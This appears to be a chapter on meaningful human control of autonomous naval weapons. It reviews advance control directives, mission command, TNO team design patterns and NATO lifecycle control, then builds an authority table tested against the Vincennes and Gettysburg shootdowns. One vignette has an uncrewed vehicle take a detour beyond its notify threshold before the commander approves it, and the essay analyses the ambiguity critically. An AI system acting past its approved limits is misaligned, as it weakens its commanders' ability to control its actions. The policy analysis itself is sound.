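In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an advance control directive for systems that act too fast, too slowly or too far away for anyone to supervise. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients write down which treatments they want or refuse in case they later cannot decide. An advance control directive would similarly record what people want the system to do and what they refuse to let it do.

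The commander first works through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and people with operational experience. The simulation slows down or speeds up events to suit human thinking, so a 30-second missile raid might take an hour, with a pause at every choice, and a month-long underwater patrol might take an afternoon. The team uses these sessions to decide what the system must never do, what it may do and what should trigger each action. The commander then signs the directive. During the mission, the system compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, carries out the matching actions and keeps a record for later review.

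The directive would describe the system, the conditions it suits, the permitted missions and the legal obligations. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and distinguish the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorised. Finally, it would cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged craft and record-keeping. Frigate crews already write if-then rules, and the directive would add reasons and named responsibilities to them.

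The proposal assumes that commanders choose freely, can reason about hypothetical cases and have all the relevant facts. As with informed consent, a commander who signs based on misleading or partial information has not given valid approval. The proposal also assumes that the simulation resembles the real mission.

The strongest objection comes from the medical precedent. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives "fail to be linked to outcomes of importance", because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. In war, an enemy also changes the conditions on purpose. Devitt replies that machines differ from patients because a military can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and the machine will not deviate from its directive. That answers the worry about disobedience, but the machine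 will also follow its directive in situations the directive does not fit.

### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement based on mission command, a practice with Prussian origins in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to work out how to do it. The paper would extend this practice to machines. A machine could also delegate parts of its task to other machines, so one statement of intent might govern a whole group. That would cover the earlier case in which software passes a target from a jammed launcher to another ship.

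Hepworth and colleagues object that meaningful human control requires constant supervision, which slows decisions and needs radio links that an enemy can jam. But they define such control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Several accounts described earlier, including tracking and tracing, do not require this, so some of what Hepworth and colleagues call command would already count as control under those accounts.

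A fictional evacuation on land illustrates the idea. Enemy fire leaves a soldier unconscious, and air defences in the area rule out an airlift. The commander gives an uncrewed ground vehicle a spoken order to take the soldier to surgery. Its software offers a fast but exposed route, a partly covered track and a slow, well-hidden path. After comparing the estimated times and risks, the commander picks the partly covered track. The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and, if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time, to "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle repeats the mission and its main constraints back to the commander.

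The vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which does not get through at first, and takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the message when the vehicle is partway round and approves the detour. The soldier reaches the field hospital.

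Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative of a good subordinate. But the commander asked only to be notified above 5%, while their narrative treats 5% as a limit and the detour as unapproved. At sea, this ambiguity could kill people. If the link fails, an uncrewed vessel ordered to "tell me if the target leaves the area" is still allowed to fire, whereas the order "do not fire if the target leaves the area" forbids it.

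The late approval was still useful because the vehicle could have turned round. It would be useless if the commander received the message after an interceptor had hit an airliner. Delay was also likely to kill the wounded soldier, whereas an uncrewed vessel searching for enemy ships can often wait.

The most serious difficulty is whether a machine can interpret intent at all. Robert Bunker had earlier given a mixed answer. Hepworth and colleagues change this to "yes", partly because a fictional machine succeeds in their vignette. They also concede that researchers have not measured or even defined what a machine understands. They reply that commanders need only confidence that the machine behaves reliably within limits, not mutual trust, which a machine cannot offer. This is a fair answer if a navy has tested the machine in similar conditions, so the proposal depends on the quality of that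 testing.

Repeating an order back is a familiar safeguard. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly from the US Army's research laboratory, describe how subordinates restate a mission and then explain their plan in detail, including its risks and how they will coordinate with other units, so that commanders can correct misunderstandings before anyone acts. Software can repeat a constraint word for word and still apply it differently from how the commander meant it. Commanders would learn more from seeing, before the mission, how the software handles awkward cases, such as a target that leaves the area while the link is down.

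### Reserving moral decisions for people

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at the Dutch institute TNO, divides authority by type of decision. It requires people to make all moral decisions, which it defines as those that affect human values such as safety or privacy. A machine may carry out a moral decision only after people have made it.

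Designers begin by studying the technology and the mission. With military staff, ethicists and representatives of civilians, they look for moments when values conflict. They then choose a "team design pattern", a template for dividing the work, test it with users and revise it. *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (van Diggelen, 2019) gives a naval scenario that shows how the patterns differ. Small craft are moving towards a warship, some probably fishing boats and others probably fast attack craft.

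In one pattern, software tracks all the boats until an officer sees that fishermen may be in danger and takes over. In a second, an officer makes the moral decision during planning, for example by forbidding fire at any boat slower than 25 knots, and the software applies the rule. In a third, the officer sets the rule beforehand and also looks at each target just before firing. In a fourth, the software detects morally sensitive cases and refers them to a person.

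Van Diggelen and colleagues generally favour deciding both early, when there is more time to think, and late, when information is better. They assume that the person has enough time and knowledge to decide, and that someone or something notices when a moral decision arises. They cite existing practice with the Goalkeeper anti-missile gun, which crews set to autonomous mode only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

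TNO tested an early design with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual mission with unarmed robot dogs. Some did not want control if it meant approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight, and found it hard to tell whether a robot in view was their own. TNO recorded how in control the soldiers felt, but not whether they would have caught a robot's mistake.

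The weak point in the proposal by van Diggelen and colleagues is the line between making a moral decision and carrying one out. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch. This is less clear for a mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound, or an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The researchers admit that the boundary "is not clearly definable" and leave it to expert judgement. They also rule out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would forbid software from merging tracks or ranking threats, since both affect whom a ship shoots at. A more practical approach could be to let software do this work but treat the rules it follows as moral decisions that people have to make and review.

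### Control from design to debriefing

A NATO research group that included van Diggelen and Devitt spread control over the whole life of a system. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Dstl, describes the group's approach, in which law and policy set the conditions for design, testing, training and mission planning. Commanders and operators then use the system within limits, and a debriefing afterwards feeds what they learned back into the earlier stages.

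The group built on six aspects of control that an earlier NATO team had identified: freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. For each aspect, it drafted example requirements that engineers could test, leaving each project to set the thresholds. Suppose a navy requires that an officer have at least ten seconds to consider a shot. The frigate in the earlier example met this requirement against the slow missile, but when it used its own radar against the fast one, it had only five seconds. The navy would know before buying the system that it must control the second kind of shot through limits set beforehand.

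The group published its final report, NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, in December 2025. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the report identifies 17 methods, from design guidelines to training, and stresses that no universal solution exists.

Spreading control this widely depends on each stage passing its knowledge to the next, and it risks recreating the problem of many hands. Boardman and McNeish ask for clear lines of accountability and a new assessment whenever a military connects systems. They warn that people may lose control of the combined systems even if they control each one individually. They consider quick reassessment during an operation necessary but difficult. The *Gettysburg*, which had rejoined its group about three days before it shot down the jet, would have needed such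 a reassessment.

### Approvals that cover unforeseen acts

All these proposals rely on decisions that people make in advance, so an approval may cover a situation nobody had in mind. Suppose the destroyer's directive requires it to break off an engagement if a friendly aircraft comes close to the target, and the frigate's directive requires it to engage any missile that the destroyer stops engaging. Each commander has approved a sensible directive, but together the two directives make the frigate fire near the aircraft that the destroyer was protecting.

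In reply, proponents can cite Devitt, who would restrict machines to acts that people can plan for and notes that tests should cover what happens when several systems overlap. Simulating the two directives together would probably reveal the clash. Devitt's system would also compare each situation with its approved scenarios and could take no action if none matched. This safeguard depends on detecting the mismatch, and Devitt concedes that it may be very hard for an AI system to detect when its own output is unreliable. If 20 of 1,000 encounters fell outside the scenarios and the software detected 90% of those, it would still apply the wrong instructions twice.

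Hepworth and colleagues would shape the machine's choices with constraints similar to those on its commander, rather than try to predict every act. They point out that human subordinates also depart from orders when circumstances change. The comparison is limited because a machine cannot refuse an unlawful order as a captain can. The TNO researchers' approach allows a human check at the last moment, if there is time. Boardman and McNeish mention limits on time, area and behaviour, and conditions for aborting the mission.

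Together, these replies are fairly convincing for a half-hour of defence against fast, low missiles in open water, because there are few kinds of act to foresee and limits on each shot also limit the group. They are much weaker for a six-hour search among merchant ships. An approval would be easier to defend if it expired quickly and stated separately whether machines may engage a target, hand one to another ship or take one over from another ship.

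### An authority table for two ships

One table could combine parts of all four proposals for a destroyer and a frigate. In this example, the destroyer's captain is also the group's air-defence commander. Both captains have approved, for 30 minutes, automatic fire at any contact that is closing on the ships, flying below 100 m and faster than 250 m/s, and giving no friendly IFF reply.

| Action | Who may take it | Condition |
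|---|---|---|
| Change an identity | One air warfare officer can remove a "hostile" label; adding one takes an officer on each ship | The label carries its recorded evidence, and each officer judges before seeing the other's answer |
| Accept a joint plan | The group commander, and the frigate's captain for the frigate's part | Both consent before the first launch |
| Fire | Each captain, or an officer the captain names | Software fires alone only within the automatic limits |
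| Veto a shot from one ship | That ship's captain | Before the other ship fires under the plan |
| Veto a target | Any watch officer on either ship | Both ships hold fire until the group commander cites new evidence |
| Reassign another ship's weapon | The captain of the ship that carries it | That captain may consent beforehand for targets within the automatic limits |
| Raise the level of automation | Both captains together | Software may never raise it, and any watch officer may lower it |

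Identity labels need an exception for self-defence. Contacts within the automatic limits need no second officer. A captain who expects an immediate attack and cannot get an answer in time may fire without one.

The defaults apply when people or equipment fail to produce a clear answer:

| Situation | Default |
|---|---|
| Recommendations conflict | Within the automatic limits, the ships follow the plan they have accepted; otherwise they hold fire until an officer has compared the evidence |
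| IFF fails | A missing reply no longer counts as evidence, and software fires alone only at contacts that also emit a missile's radar signal |
| The data link fails | The joint plan lapses, each ship defends a sector agreed beforehand, and vetoes of targets stay in force |
| A veto arrives late | A target veto still applies, so the ship stops guiding any missile in flight; a captain can no longer withdraw one ship's shot for tactical reasons |

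The late-veto rule limits the freedom of the frigate's captain to refuse to fire. Once the destroyer has fired at one missile, relying on the frigate to engage the other, the captain may still refuse if the target looks like an airliner, but not to save an interceptor.

### *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* under these rules

The identity rule would have been most likely to help on the *Vincennes*. Rogers turned the firing key about four minutes after the first announcement of a possible F-14. To label the aircraft "hostile", an officer would have had to attach the recorded IFF reply, and the combat system had recorded only a civilian code. The officer would also have had to ask *Sides*, whose captain, Carlson, had judged the aircraft to be no threat. Carlson assumed that the cruiser's crew had better information, so asking him would have helped most if he had answered before learning what they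 believed. No navy is likely to remove a captain's right of self-defence, so Rogers could still have fired, but he would have known that another captain disagreed.

The table would not have addressed other errors on that ship, such as the system reusing a track number or an officer reporting a falling altitude while his screen showed it rising. It also cannot ensure that consent is informed. Admiral Less's agreement to the shot would have satisfied a rule requiring his approval, even though he could not check the aircraft's identity.

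The IFF default addresses the right fault on the *Gettysburg*, but it might never have taken effect, because somebody has to declare IFF unreliable and the officers who took over the watch did not know that it was. To prevent this, the warning would have to stay on every screen until an engineer cleared it. A second ship might not have helped either, because the Navy found the same interoperability problem across its fleet. Since the *Gettysburg* ran the group's air defence, its captain would have approved the plan as group commander and then fired as captain, which removes an independent check.

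This accident exposes a gap in the veto rule, because a veto applies to only one target. By the time anyone noticed friendly symbols on the first jet, the ship had already fired at it, and the second jet was a separate contact about a minute behind. A veto of the first target would have left the second exposed. The table therefore needs another command, "stop all fire", and people outside the two operations rooms must be able to send it. The first person in the group to notice the mistake was a military lawyer. In the minute available, that command might have stopped the ship from firing at the second jet, though it would have come too late for the first.

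### The price of strict defaults

Holding fire when IFF fails would have protected the American jets, but it can be disastrous in a heavy raid. In a hypothetical raid, ten contacts give no friendly reply, and the equipment misses half of all friendly replies. An interceptor hits 80% of the time, a ship's gun stops half of the missiles that the interceptors miss, and friendly aircraft stay out of the gun's reach. The earlier calculation for the *Gettysburg* assumed that 20% of unidentified contacts were missiles, which gave a contact without a reply a 33% chance of being one. If 80% are missiles, that chance rises to 89%.

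| | Missile hits if the ships launch no interceptors | Missile hits if they do | Friendly aircraft shot down if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few missiles (33%) | 1.7 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Heavy raid (89%) | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When there are few missiles, holding back the interceptors saves five aircraft but leads to between one and two extra hits on the ships. In the heavy raid, it saves about one aircraft and leads to three or four extra hits. The exception for contacts that emit a missile's radar signal would reduce the extra hits, provided the ships can match the signal to the right track, which older receivers often could not do. Otherwise the captains need a stricter default for quiet periods and a looser one for raids, and have to agree in advance who declares that a raid has begun.

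Losing the data link reduces both coordination and the time available to respond. The frigate's margin against the fast missile falls from 21 seconds to 5 when it can no longer use the uncrewed vessel's track. In the earlier example with two threats, an average of 0.6 threats survived under the joint plan. If both ships fire at the first threat because neither knows what the other is doing, the average rises to 1.02. Agreed sectors that give each ship one threat reduce it to 0.8 at worst.

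The second officer might take 15 seconds to answer. Against the slow missile, that would leave 29 of the frigate's 44 seconds. The frigate's own radar would give less than 15 seconds' warning of the fast one, so the automatic limits have to cover such missiles. A slow attack drone falls outside those limits, but at 50 m/s it needs almost seven minutes to cover 20 km, so the officers would have time to confer.

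Giving many people a veto also means that more good shots are wrongly blocked. If six officers each wrongly veto 5% of good shots, and do so independently, together they will block about 26%. But if each would notice a mistake 30% of the time, the six together would catch about 88% of mistakes. Officers who all watch the same tracks would catch fewer, so a navy would gain more from giving one veto to someone with a separate source of information than from giving several to people looking at the same screen.
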